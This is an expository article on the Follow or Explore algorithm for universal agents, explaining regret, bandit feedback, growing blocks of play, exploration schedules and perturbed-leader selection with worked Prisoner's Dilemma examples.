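# Follow-or-explore algorithms for universal agents and the cost of their caution

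## Agents, experts and regret

A universal agent is a program meant to do well in any computable environment, meaning any whose behaviour a computer program could generate, without knowing in advance which one it faces. Work on such agents is mostly theoretical, since the known constructions need far too much computation to run in full. One of these is Follow or Explore (FoE), which the computer scientists Jan Poland and Marcus Hutter gave its main form in 2005. An FoE agent chooses among a collection of ready-made strategies without trying to work out what its environment is. It puts one strategy in control for a while, usually one with a good record so far, and switches at random times to try others. In *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, Poland and Hutter (2005) proved that, in the long run, the agent's average loss is no higher than that of any strategy in the collection, even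 if the collection contains all computable strategies. They also called the design "too defensive" and expected it to learn too slowly in practice, because it keeps exploring long after it has enough evidence.

### The decision problem

At each step, an agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation and a loss, a number between 0 (nothing went wrong) and 1 (the worst outcome). The agent may use the whole history of actions, observations and losses to choose its next action. A policy, or strategy, is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) uses the same setup with rewards instead of losses; flipping the sign converts one to the other.

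The problem is harder when the agent's actions affect what happens later. Weather forecasting is a passive problem because the forecast has no effect on the weather. In a reactive environment, earlier actions have later consequences, as when an opponent in a repeated game retaliates. Farias and Megiddo (2004), in *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*, note that these environments call for a more careful balance between trying experts out and relying on the good ones. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, pointed out that most learning theory until then had dealt with passive problems, and that for reactive problems it is often impossible to prove a useful performance bound in general. A universal agent cannot avoid reactive problems, because many computable environments are reactive.

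### Experts and the master algorithm

An expert is a strategy, good or bad, that recommends an action after any history. Even a strategy that always recommends the same action is an expert. In their experiments on two-player games where each player has two moves, Poland and Hutter used 16 experts. Each was a lookup table with a fixed reply to each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible tables. The master algorithm decides at each step which expert to follow.

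Before play starts, each expert i gets a prior weight $w^i > 0$, and the weights add up to at most 1. With n experts and no reason to prefer any of them, each gets 1/n. No uniform distribution exists over an infinite list, so some experts in such a list must get larger weights than others. The complexity of an expert is $k^i = -\ln w^i$, which grows as the weight shrinks. Each of the 16 lookup tables has weight 1/16 and complexity 2.8, and an expert with weight $2^{-20}$ has complexity 13.9.

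These numbers appear in the performance guarantees, in a form that depends on the feedback the master receives. Under full feedback, it receives the loss of every expert after each step. Under bandit feedback, it receives only the loss of the expert it followed, like a gambler who sees only the payout of the slot machine he played. Poland and Hutter report that guarantees typically depend on the complexity k of the best expert under full feedback, but on a quantity larger than 1/w under bandit feedback, and that in general no analysis can remove this gap. For the expert with weight $2^{-20}$, the value would be 13.9 under full feedback and more than a million under bandit feedback.

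FoE nevertheless uses bandit feedback because the environment may be reactive. Suppose one expert always plays 0, another always plays 1, and the loss is 0 as long as the agent repeats its first action but 1 forever after any switch. The master starts with 0. An agent that played 1 from the beginning would also have lost nothing, but this information doesn't help the master, which needs an estimate of how the second expert would do after a first move of 0. Following that expert now would bring a loss of 1 at every step. A master could track which experts happen to agree with its own past actions and learn from those, but Poland and Hutter considered this possibly resource-intensive and discarded everything except the loss of the expert in control.

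In the literature on experts, whatever sets the losses is called the adversary, because the guarantees have to hold even for the worst possible losses. An oblivious adversary fixes all losses beforehand. An adaptive adversary can look at the master's past choices before it assigns the next losses, but it can't see the master's current choice. Master algorithms use random numbers because an adaptive adversary can exploit a deterministic rule. Suppose a master uses such a rule to choose between two experts. The adversary can work out which expert the master will follow next, give that expert a loss of 1 and give the other a loss of 0. After any number of rounds T, the master has lost T. The two experts have lost T between them, so the better one has lost at most T/2, and the master trails it by at least T/2, an average of at least 1/2 per round.

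### Regret

The master's regret with respect to an expert is the master's total loss minus the expert's total loss. Five rounds with two experts, A and B, are enough to show how it behaves:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Loss of B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Master follows | B | A | A | B | A | |
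| Master's loss | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 2.3 |

The master's regret is 2.3 − 1.5 = 0.8 with respect to A, or 0.16 per round, and 2.3 − 3.0 = −0.7 with respect to B, or −0.14 per round. Regret can be negative with respect to every expert at once. A master that happened to follow the better expert in each round would have lost only 0.7 in total. Under bandit feedback, the master would observe only A's losses in rounds 2, 3 and 5 and B's in rounds 1 and 4, and would have to estimate the rest of the table.

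A master algorithm is asymptotically optimal if its average regret falls to zero or below with respect to every expert i in the class:

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \frac{\ell^{\,\text{master}}_{1:T}-\ell^{\,i}_{1:T}}{T}\ \le\ 0 \quad\text{almost surely.}$$

Here $\ell_{1:T}$ is the total loss over the first T steps, and "almost surely" means with probability 1 over the random draws. The total regret may keep growing as long as it grows more slowly than T. If it grows like √T, for instance, it is 10 after 100 steps and 100 after 10,000 steps, while the average regret per step drops from 0.1 to 0.01. So the property by itself sets no limit on how long the agent can keep incurring high losses while it learns.

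Regret has a second limitation, which matters only in reactive environments. It compares losses on the history that actually occurred, so expert A's loss in round 4 is what A would have lost in that round given everything the master had already done. In a reactive environment, A might have reached a much better position had it been in control from the start. Comparison with that hypothetical run (policy regret) is a different and much harder standard. Poland and Hutter state explicitly that their guarantees are relative to the experts' performance on the actual sequence. They give experts control for increasingly long blocks to bring the two standards together where the environment allows it.

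### Two routes to a universal agent

The better-known way to build a universal agent is Bayesian. The agent starts with a class of models, each a complete description of how an environment might behave, and gives each a prior weight. As observations come in, models that predicted them well gain weight. The agent then plans as if the weighted mixture of all the models were the real environment.

AIXI is this idea applied to all programs. At step t it takes the action

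$$a_t \;=\; \arg\max_{a}\ \max_{p\,\in\, P_t(a)}\ \sum_{q\,\in\, Q_t} 2^{-\mathrm{len}(q)}\; V_{t:m}(p,q).$$

Here q is a program that simulates an environment, and $Q_t$ contains the programs that, given the agent's past actions, reproduce exactly the observations and rewards received so far. Each program has weight $2^{-\mathrm{len}(q)}$, so one extra bit of length halves the weight. $P_t(a)$ contains the policies that agree with the agent's past actions and take action a now, and $V_{t:m}(p,q)$ is the total reward policy p would collect in environment q from step t up to a final step m, the horizon. AIXI discards every environment that the evidence contradicts, favours the simple ones among those that remain, finds the plan with the highest weighted reward across them, and takes that plan's first action. It repeats this after each new observation. No computer can run AIXI exactly, which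 Hutter names as the model's major drawback. AIξ is the same agent with any chosen class of environments and weights in place of all programs.

Guarantees for the Bayesian route usually assume that the true environment is in the class. Under this assumption, they are strong for passive problems. Poland and Hutter cite a bound under which the average expected loss exceeds that of a predictor who knows the truth by at most $2\sqrt{k/t}$, where k is the complexity of the true environment. If that environment has a weight of $2^{-100}$, the excess is at most 0.17 after 10,000 steps and 0.017 after a million. For reactive problems, the only result is that AIξ reaches the optimal average loss in every environment of the class if some single policy does. If no such policy exists, the theorem gives no guarantee. The assumption about the truth is mild when the class contains all computable environments,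 but it can easily fail when the class is small. In the game experiments, AIξ's models used only the previous round, so they did not strictly include an opponent that cooperates after two cooperative moves in a row, though they did include a randomised imitation of it.

The expert approach assigns weights to strategies, without modelling the environment or making assumptions about it. It can use the same set of programs as AIXI, but it treats each program as a strategy the agent might follow, whereas AIXI treats each as an environment the agent might be in. *How to Use Expert Advice* (1995), a typical example, analyses the prediction of a sequence of bits with no assumption about how the sequence arises, and measures success by the number of mistakes beyond those of the best expert.

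The guarantee is only relative to the experts in the class. If every expert loses 0.8 per step, a master that also loses 0.8 per step meets it. This is hardly a drawback for passive problems under full feedback, because Poland and Hutter observe that the worst-case bounds for expert advice imply Bayesian-type bounds with slightly larger constants, and they call expert advice in a sense the stronger method of prediction. That argument does not carry over to reactive environments, where the master competes with experts who have to start from whatever situation it has put them in, and they may all be doing badly.

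### Two kinds of caution

Poland and Hutter use "defensive" to describe a learner that keeps exploring at a rate set for the worst case, because an adversary may have produced everything it has seen so far and may be about to change the losses. This is nearly the reverse of caution in the ordinary sense, which makes an agent explore too little because untested actions might do harm. Their example has one good and one bad expert. Long after it is clear from the records which is which, FoE still explores with probability $t^{-1/4}$ at its t-th decision, which is one time in ten at the 10,000th decision and one in a hundred at the hundred-millionth.

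The drawback that gives the 2005 paper its title comes from this excess of exploration. Fear of harm matters in environments where a mistake is permanent. The two kinds of caution conflict there, because a learner that never stops exploring will eventually try the action that ruins it. AIXI can also explore too little, because in some situations the weighted sum undervalues an exploratory move, not because AIXI fears harm.

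### From Hannan to FoE

Poland and Hutter trace the core of their method to a 1957 paper on repeated games by the statistician James Hannan. Hannan proposed adding random noise to each option's past score and then following the option with the best noisy score. Asymptotic optimality is still called Hannan-consistency. Expert advice became a popular topic in machine learning in the 1990s, at first with full feedback. Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire studied the adversarial bandit problem in their 1995 conference paper *Gambling in a Rigged Casino*. In the journal article that followed in 2002, they proved that with n equally weighted experts, some loss growing with √n is unavoidable.

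All this work judged experts by their loss in single steps. De Farias and Megiddo (2003), in *How to Combine Expert (and Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment?*, showed that this can fail when actions have later consequences. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. The earlier algorithms settled into mutual defection. Their algorithm accounts for the long-term effect on the opponent and can bring about cooperation. It works with finitely many experts, and its analysis gives no speed of convergence.

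Poland and Hutter set out to supply both missing pieces. Their first version, *Master Algorithms for Active Experts Problems based on Increasing Loss Values* (Poland and Hutter, January 2005), already handled infinitely many experts, but its universal form was computationally infeasible. In the July paper that introduced FoE under that name, they limited each expert's computing time, which makes the universal form computable, and proved that the average regret shrinks at least as fast as $T^{-1/10}$. At that rate, halving the regret takes about a thousand times as many steps. They could improve the exponent to almost −1/3, which reduces that factor to about eight, but only by enlarging another term in the bound, which grows with a high power of 1/w.

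## Following one expert for growing blocks of time

A master algorithm that changes experts at every step gets little evidence of what any of them would achieve if followed without interruption. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is a simple example. In each round, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the version Poland and Hutter used in their game experiments, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator 0. The opponent here plays tit-for-tat, so it cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move.

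### Why one step is too short

For example, one expert might always cooperate and another always defect, against an opponent that repeats the agent's previous move. If the agent cooperated last round, defecting now earns 4 and cooperating earns 3. If it defected, defecting now earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. The defecting expert earns one point more in both cases. Yet an agent that always cooperates earns 3 per round, while one that always defects earns 1 per round after the first. Defecting lowers the payoff in the next round, and that loss counts against whichever expert the agent is following by then.

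Blocks of two rounds are enough to reverse the result:

| Block length | Opponent starts by cooperating: cooperate / defect | Opponent starts by defecting: cooperate / defect | Lead of the cooperating expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 / 4 | 0 / 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 6 / 5 | 3 / 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 / 6 | 6 / 3 | 3 |
| B | 3B / (B + 3) | (3B − 3) / B | 2B − 3 |

Regret has the same defect if it compares experts step by step on the history that occurred. An agent that cooperates for 1,000 rounds earns 3,000. The opponent cooperated throughout, so the defecting expert would have earned 4,000 on that history, and the agent's regret is 1,000. An agent that defects for 1,000 rounds earns 1,003. The cooperating expert would have earned 3 on that history, so this agent's regret is −1,000, which is lower than the cooperating agent's even though it earned only about a third as much.

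The block length needed depends on the opponent. Poland and Hutter also used stricter versions of tit-for-tat, which start by defecting and cooperate only after the agent has cooperated two or three times in a row. If an opponent requires m cooperative moves in a row, a cooperating expert that takes over after a run of defections earns nothing for m rounds and 3 per round after that, for a total of 3(B − m) in a block of B rounds. The defecting expert earns B. Cooperating earns more once B exceeds 1.5m, which means two rounds for ordinary tit-for-tat, four for m = 2 and five for m = 3. The master isn't given m, and no fixed block length is enough for every m, which is a good reason to let the blocks grow without limit.

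### The strategic experts method

Earlier experts algorithms typically picked an expert afresh at every step, with a probability that rose exponentially with the expert's average past reward. They had no means of connecting the opponent's cooperative moves with their own. The Strategic Experts Algorithm of de Farias and Megiddo instead divides time into phases and leaves one expert in control throughout each phase. Phase i runs as follows:

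1. With probability 1/i, the master explores, which means that it picks one of the r experts at random with equal chances. Otherwise it picks the expert with the highest average reward so far and settles ties at random.
2. It adds one to N, the number of phases the chosen expert has had, and follows that expert for N steps.
3. It works out the average reward $\tilde R$ over those N steps and updates the expert's overall average M:

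$$M \;\leftarrow\; M+\frac{2}{N+1}\,\bigl(\tilde R-M\bigr).$$

An expert's first phase therefore lasts one step, its second two steps and its third three. After N phases, the expert has controlled 1 + 2 + … + N = N(N + 1)/2 steps. The latest phase makes up 2/(N + 1) of these steps, so using this factor keeps M equal to the expert's average reward per step over all the steps it controlled. The master does not estimate what the expert would have earned at other times.

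Against tit-for-tat, the averages end up in the right order even if every phase starts in the way that favours defection most. Suppose each phase of the cooperating expert begins just after a defection, and each phase of the defecting expert begins just after a cooperative move. After N phases each, the averages are

$$M_{\text{cooperate}} = 3-\frac{6}{N+1},\qquad M_{\text{defect}} = 1+\frac{6}{N+1}.$$

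They start at 0 and 4, draw level at 2 after five phases, and from the sixth phase on the cooperating expert leads.

De Farias and Megiddo proved two guarantees. One needs no assumptions about the opponent or the experts. With probability 1, the master's long-run average reward is at least as high as the best long-run average that any expert achieved in its own phases. Once an expert's average has fallen clearly below the best, the master follows that expert only when it explores, and exploration becomes so rare that the expert's share of the phases shrinks to zero. Its share of the steps shrinks too, because an expert with few phases has only had short ones. An expert whose average keeps recovering and then sinking again is harder to handle. Lowering an average over N phases takes a number of further phases proportional to N, and all of them have to be exploratory, since a better expert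 is available in the meantime.

This guarantee implies that if one of the experts plays a maximin strategy, the master secures at least the maximin reward, which is the highest reward any strategy can secure against every possible opponent.

The other guarantee compares the master with what each expert could achieve against the same opponent if it had control all the time. For this, de Farias and Megiddo had to assume that the opponent is "flexible". An opponent is flexible with respect to expert e if there are constants $\mu_e$, c and τ > 1/4 such that

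$$\mathbb{E}\,\Bigl|\,\frac1s\sum_{j=s_0+1}^{s_0+s}R_j-\mu_e\Bigr|\;\le\;\frac{c}{s^{\tau}}$$

for every starting step $s_0$, every history up to that step and every number of steps s. Here $R_j$ is the reward at step j while expert e is in control. In words, an expert that stays in control long enough earns about $\mu_e$ per step, whatever happened before it took over. Tit-for-tat meets this condition with $\mu$ = 3 for the cooperating expert, $\mu$ = 1 for the defecting one, and c = 3 and τ = 1 for both, because the starting position changes a run's total reward by at most 3 points. If the opponent is flexible with respect to every expert, each expert's average converges to its $\mu_e$, and the master's long-run average reward is at least the highest of these values.

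Many opponents with limited memory are flexible. One example is a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of internal states according to what happens in the game. Such an opponent is flexible if the expert is also a finite automaton and the pair always ends up circulating among the same set of joint states. The automata can be any size, since more states slow convergence but don't change the limit. An opponent is not flexible if it permanently punishes the agent for its opening moves.

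With an exploration probability of 1/i, learning can be extremely slow. Suppose the defecting expert is chosen for the first phase against tit-for-tat. Its average drops quickly and then stays just above 1. Each of the cooperating expert's phases then begins after a defection, so its average is 0 after one phase, 1 after two and 1.5 after three. It therefore needs three phases to take the lead, all from exploration. The expected number of exploratory phases it gets is (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/i)/2, which doesn't reach three until phase 616. By then the defecting expert has played roughly 190,000 rounds.

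### Four ways to schedule exploration

In their 2004 paper, Farias and Megiddo turned the algorithm into a general method that allows other exploration probabilities and other rules for the phase length. They also weakened the flexibility assumption, which requires an expert's average reward to approach the same number from every history. Their new analysis needs only a lower bound on that average. An expert's τ-value is the highest average reward that it can secure from every history, apart from a shortfall of at most $c_\tau/s^\tau$ after s steps. An expert that earns 3 per step after some histories and 3.5 after others violates flexibility but still has a τ-value of 3.

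The phases grow as before. If the expected number of exploratory phases grows without limit but shrinks to zero as a fraction of all phases, then with probability 1 the master's long-run average reward is at least the highest τ-value among the experts.

Farias and Megiddo also bounded the probability that the master still trails this value by more than a given margin after i phases. The bound has two terms. Exploration before some intermediate phase $i_0$ reduces one of them, because it improves the master's knowledge of the experts, and exploration after $i_0$ increases the other, because it takes time away from the best expert. The paper's four variants balance the two in different ways. In the table, r is the number of experts and ε the margin of error:

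| Variant | How the master explores | Number of phases needed | Long-run guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-exploit | Always up to phase $i_0$, never afterwards | Polynomial in 1/ε and r, growing as $r^{1.5}$ | Best τ-value, within a margin fixed beforehand |
| Polynomially vanishing exploration | With probability $i^{-\alpha}$, where 0 < α < 1 | Polynomial in 1/ε and r, with powers that depend on α | Best τ-value |
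| Constant-frequency exploration | With a small constant probability | Order $r^2/\varepsilon^5$, up to a logarithm | Best τ-value minus ε |
| Constant phase length L | On any of the schedules above | Linear in r for explore-then-exploit and for constant frequency | No better than the best τ-value minus $c_\tau/L^\tau$ |

Explore-then-exploit minimises the bound for any given number of phases, but it is hard to recommend for an unknown environment. The right moment to stop exploring depends on quantities the agent may not be able to observe, and if the environment's behaviour changes after that moment, the master can't learn the change.

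Letting the exploration probability shrink over time avoids both problems, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast. With probability 1/i, the expected number of exploratory phases up to phase i is at most ln i + 1, and the number of phases needed grows exponentially in 1/ε and in r. With probability $i^{-\alpha}$, the growth is polynomial. In the tit-for-tat example with α = 1/2, the cooperating expert's third exploratory phase is expected by phase 18, after about 120 rounds, compared with phase 616 under probability 1/i.

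The number of phases needed also depends on α. It is the larger of two quantities, which grow as 1/ε to the power (3 − α)/(1 − α) and to the power 2/α. The first exponent becomes large when α is close to 1 and the master explores too little, and the second when α is close to 0 and it explores too much. The exponents are equal, at about 4.6, when α is near 0.44. At α = 1/4 the larger one is 8. FoE's exploration rate, $t^{-1/4}$, corresponds to α = 1/4, although its guarantees come from a different analysis.

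Constant-frequency exploration suits environments that may change, because the master never stops testing, but it leaves a permanent gap of up to ε. The exploration rate needed for a given gap can be very low. With 16 experts, rewards between 0 and 1 and a gap of 0.1, Farias and Megiddo's formula gives a rate below one phase in 3,200.

All these counts are in phases, which makes the method look faster than it is because the phases grow. If one expert gets nearly all of the first $i$ phases, those phases take about $i^2/2$ steps. On the order of $1/\varepsilon^5$ phases can therefore take on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ steps, which corresponds to FoE's published rate of $T^{-1/10}$.

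The slow pace of growing phases is the reason to consider phases of constant length. Growing phases pick up regularities of any length, so if the environment runs through a cycle, the method learns each expert's long-term value however long the cycle is. Constant phases of L steps give results sooner, but their guarantee has a shortfall that further play doesn't remove. For the cooperating expert against tit-for-tat, the shortfall is 3/L, so phases of ten rounds guarantee at most 2.7 per round out of a possible 3. The actual loss may be smaller, since a master that follows the cooperating expert in consecutive phases earns the full 3, because only the first of these phases starts badly.

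### Master time and basic time

FoE uses the same idea with a different rule for the length of a block. Basic time counts single actions, and master time counts blocks. At block t, the master decides at random whether to explore, picks an expert accordingly and follows it for $B_t$ steps. It then adds up the losses from those steps and treats the sum as a single loss, after which master time advances to t + 1.

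The length $B_t$ depends only on t, so an expert that the master is trying out gets as many steps as the perturbed leader would have had. In the Strategic Experts Algorithm, the length depends on how often the expert has already had control. At phase 616 of the example above, the master would test the cooperating expert for about three rounds, while the defecting expert's phases last more than 600. Short tests limit the loss from a bad expert, but they give a neglected expert little time to perform well. FoE's tests get longer for every expert over time, so an expert that needs many steps to perform well eventually gets them, even if it has never been in control before. Longer tests also increase the loss from trying a bad expert.

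A block's loss can be as high as $B_t$, but the usual analyses of experts algorithms assume a fixed limit on losses. In the January 2005 forerunner of FoE, Poland and Hutter let the limit rise slowly with $t$, and they presented $t^{1/8}$ as just one workable choice. They later remarked that algorithms which weight experts by past performance also cope with slowly growing losses. They therefore considered it straightforward to adapt the bandit algorithm of Auer and his colleagues to reactive environments in the same way, at least for finitely many experts.

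The proofs do require the growth to be slow. For finitely many experts with equal weights, the published schedule is $B_t = \lfloor t^{1/8} \rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down. For arbitrary weights, including those on an infinite class, it is $B_t = \lfloor t^{1/16} \rfloor$. Poland and Hutter note that similar bounds hold for other schedules that grow more slowly than $t^{1/4}$, and they used $t^{0.24}$ in their simulations to speed up learning. The table gives the number of the first block of each length, with $t^{0.24}$ also rounded down:

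| Schedule | Length 2 | Length 3 | Length 4 | Length 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t^{1/16}$ | 65,536 | 43,046,721 | 4,294,967,296 | about 153 billion |
| $t^{1/8}$ | 256 | 6,561 | 65,536 | 390,625 |
| $t^{0.24}$ | 18 | 98 | 323 | 818 |

In basic time, blocks of three steps begin after about 86 million steps under $t^{1/16}$, after 12,865 steps under $t^{1/8}$ and after 177 steps under $t^{0.24}$.

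The early blocks also affect later choices, because FoE ranks experts by their total past loss. In the tit-for-tat example, the cooperating expert falls one point further behind the other expert in every block of one round and makes up one point in every block of two rounds. Under $t^{1/8}$, it is 255 points behind when the two-round blocks begin, so it needs 255 of them to catch up, which it does at the end of block 510, after 765 rounds. Catching up takes 131,070 blocks, or 196,605 rounds, under $t^{1/16}$, and 34 blocks, or 51 rounds, under $t^{0.24}$. These are expected values, and the random bonus and the noise in the master's loss estimates will shift the actual moment.

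The difference between the schedules is much larger against less forgiving opponents. If an opponent demands two cooperative moves in a row, an agent that has been defecting gains by cooperating only in blocks of at least four rounds. Until blocks reach that length, a master that has settled on defection gets almost no evidence against it. Under $t^{1/16}$, reaching it takes more than four billion blocks. That schedule makes the proof work for every set of weights, but it is hard to see how an agent using it could learn anything about a reactive opponent in practice.

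### When blocks are enough

FoE's guarantee carries over to policy regret if an expert's loss on the actual history approaches its loss in an uninterrupted run of its own. In passive problems, these two losses are always equal. In reactive problems, growing blocks make them converge for a class that Poland and Hutter call "finitely controllable tasks", in which the best expert can steer the environment into an optimal state within a fixed number of steps. The Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat is an example, since one cooperative move restores cooperation.

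Proposition 11 of their 2005 paper states this for Markov decision processes, environments in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. The agent may observe the state fully or partly. Suppose some computable strategy can always reach a sequence of states with the best possible reward within a fixed number of steps. Then FoE with the class of all computable strategies is asymptotically optimal, here relative to the best possible performance in that environment.

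Let d be the number of steps that the strategy needs to return to the ideal course from any situation the master has left behind. The strategy wastes at most d steps at the beginning of a block and follows the ideal course for the rest of it. Its excess loss per step in that block is at most about $d/B_t$, which goes to zero because $B_t$ grows without limit. In the long run, FoE's average loss is no higher than the strategy's average loss on the actual history, so FoE's average loss also approaches the optimum.

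The bound $d/B_t$ falls very slowly under the published schedules. If the strategy needs ten steps to get on course, lowering the bound to 0.1 requires blocks of 100 steps. These begin at block $10^{16}$ under $t^{1/8}$ and at block $10^{32}$ under $t^{1/16}$. Even under $t^{0.24}$, they begin only after more than 200 million blocks. The bound is pessimistic for a master that has already found the good strategy, because most of its blocks begin on the ideal course and only those that follow an exploratory block need steps to return to it.

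Under Farias and Megiddo's definition, a strategy that reaches the ideal course within d steps has τ = 1, because after s steps its average falls short of the optimum by about d/s. The definition also covers experts whose shortfall disappears more slowly, with τ below 1. Poland and Hutter expected their proposition to extend to strategies that get close to the ideal course with high probability, but only under further assumptions about how close they get and how often. Those assumptions must fit the way FoE samples its experts. The limit d must also be fixed in advance. If the number of steps needed to recover keeps growing faster than the blocks do, no block is ever long enough. This happens in some environments where a mistake is hard or impossible to undo.

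## Forced exploration, loss estimates and learning rates

The master observes only one expert's loss in each block but has to rank all the experts, and an adversary could exploit a predictable ranking. FoE therefore reserves some blocks for exploration, scales up the losses it observes there, and adds a random bonus to each expert's score. Poland and Hutter assembled these parts from existing work. With finitely many equally weighted experts, and apart from the growing blocks, FoE differs from an algorithm Brendan McMahan and Avrim Blum published in 2004 only in that FoE's exploration and learning rates change over time.

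### One block of FoE

For n experts with equal weights, block t runs as follows. The number est[i] is the estimated total loss of expert i and starts at 0.

```
toss a coin that shows "explore" with probability γ_t

if it shows "explore":
    draw an expert I, each with probability 1/n
    follow I for B_t steps and add up its losses to get ℓ
    est[I] = est[I] + ℓ · n / γ_t

otherwise:
    for each expert i, draw a random bonus q[i]
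    find the expert I with the lowest value of  η_t · est[I] + k[I] − q[I]
    follow I for B_t steps
    leave all estimates unchanged
```

Suppose there are two experts, the exploration rate is 0.1 and each block lasts one step. In 90% of blocks, the master follows the perturbed leader and records nothing, whatever the loss. It explores each expert in 5% of blocks. If the explored expert loses 0.5, the master adds 0.5 × 2/0.1 = 10 to that expert's loss estimate.

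An expert that exploration has not reached yet keeps an estimated loss of 0, so it looks better than it probably is. If the first exploratory block adds 10 to expert A's estimate, expert B ranks ahead of A until exploration reaches B, which takes another 20 blocks on average. B may lose heavily in that time without its estimate changing.

### Why the estimates are right on average

An estimate is unbiased if its expected value equals the true value. Let $\hat\ell^{\,i}_t$ be the amount that the master adds to expert i's estimate in block t, and let $\mathbb{E}_t$ be the expected value given everything that happened before the block. The master explores expert i with probability $\gamma_t/n$ and otherwise adds nothing, so

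$$\mathbb{E}_t\bigl[\hat\ell^{\,i}_t\bigr]=\frac{\gamma_t}{n}\cdot\frac{n\,\ell^{\,i}_t}{\gamma_t}+\Bigl(1-\frac{\gamma_t}{n}\Bigr)\cdot 0=\ell^{\,i}_t .$$

Dividing by the probability of the observation, which statisticians call importance weighting, exactly offsets how rarely the observation occurs. The calculation treats $\ell^{\,i}_t$ as a fixed number, so the adversary must assign a block's losses before it sees the master's choice for that block.

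The result also covers the perturbed leader. If the leader is expert i with probability $f^i$, its expected recorded loss equals its expected true loss, $\sum_i f^i\ell^{\,i}_t$, because the bonuses are independent of the coin and of the exploratory draw. Every expert has a recorded loss in every block, even if it is 0, and the algorithm can use these losses to choose the perturbed leader as if it had full feedback.

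Recording the losses without dividing would give the wrong ranking. Suppose expert A loses 0.2 per block and expert B loses 0.8, and the master follows A in 90% of blocks and B in 10%. The raw records would grow by 0.18 per block for A and 0.08 for B, so B would appear better merely because the master rarely uses it. Dividing by 0.9 and 0.1 restores the true values.

Those two divisions would also let the master learn from every block. FoE does not do this, and Poland and Hutter admitted that ignoring the others "seems an unnecessary waste of information". They needed an unbiased estimate and chose the simplest one. The probability of exploring an expert is known exactly, $\gamma_t/n$, whereas the total probability of following it also depends on how likely it is to be the perturbed leader. In their experiments, they approximated this total by simulating many draws of the bonuses and divided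 the loss from every block by it. The same proof works for this variant but gives no better guarantee.

### The price in variance

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any single run. The variance of one recorded loss is

$$\operatorname{Var}_t\bigl[\hat\ell^{\,i}_t\bigr]=\bigl(\ell^{\,i}_t\bigr)^2\Bigl(\frac{n}{\gamma_t}-1\Bigr).$$

In the example with two experts and an exploration rate of 0.1, the estimate of a true loss of 0.5 has a variance of 4.75 and a standard deviation of about 2.2, more than four times the loss.

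The errors shrink slowly relative to the totals as blocks accumulate. Suppose A loses 0.5 in every block and B loses 0.4. With full feedback, a single block would show that B is better. With an exploration rate of 0.1, each expert gets about 50 tests in 1,000 blocks, and the estimates of their total losses have expected values of 500 and 400. The difference of 100 has a standard deviation of about 90, so A still has the lower estimate in roughly 13% of runs. It takes about 3,300 blocks for the expected difference to reach two standard deviations. A master that explored in every block would need only about 320, but it would never use the estimates to choose an expert.

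More experts make this worse because each gets a smaller share of the tests. With 16 experts at the same exploration rate, the master has a 1 in 160 chance of recording a loss of 0.5 as 80.

Learning from every block helps less than one might expect. Suppose the master follows A with a total probability of 0.95 and B with 0.05, and both lose 0.5. Dividing by these probabilities makes A's estimate nearly exact, since a loss of 0.5 is recorded as 0.53. B's loss is still recorded as 10 or not at all. The variance of the difference between the two estimates falls from 10 to about 5.3 per block, and most of the remaining variance comes from B, which the master rarely follows.

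### Why the leader needs a random bonus

In blocks without exploration, FoE follows the expert

$$I_t=\arg\min_i\bigl\{\eta_t\,\hat\ell^{\,i}_{<t}+k^i-q^i_t\bigr\},\qquad P(q^i_t\ge x)=e^{-x}\ \text{ for } x\ge 0.$$

Here $\hat\ell^{\,i}_{<t}$ is the expert's estimated total loss before block t, $k^i$ is its complexity and $q^i_t$ is the bonus. Low scores are good. The bonus follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so it exceeds 1 in about 37% of draws and 5 in fewer than 1%.

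Without the bonus, the master would simply follow the expert with the best record, and this can fail badly even if nobody reacts to its choices. Hutter and Poland (2005), in *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader*, give an example from earlier work by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala. Two experts have the following losses, and the master sees both:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
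|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of expert 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Loss of expert 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier losses of expert 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Earlier losses of expert 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Leader | tie | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Loss of the leader | 0 or 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The leader is always half a point ahead and about to lose a full point. After 10,000 rounds, a master that follows the leader has lost at least 9,999, while each expert has lost about 5,000. Choosing an expert by coin toss in every round would have halved the master's loss.

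The bonuses prevent this because a small lead no longer determines which expert the master follows. If the scores of two equally weighted experts differ by x before the bonuses, the expert that is behind has the better score afterward with probability $\tfrac12 e^{-x}$. With a learning rate of 0.1, a lead of half a point in the example becomes a score difference of only 0.05, so the master follows the leader with probability 0.524 and the other expert with probability 0.476. The master's expected loss per round drops from 1 to 0.524, compared with 0.5 for either expert.

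FoE updates its records only after exploratory blocks, so the alternating losses would not mislead it in quite the same way. But following an unperturbed leader between explorations is deterministic, so an adaptive adversary can exploit it. With an exploration rate of 0.1, the adversary could make the master lose 0.95 per block on average, while the better of the two experts would lose at most 0.5.

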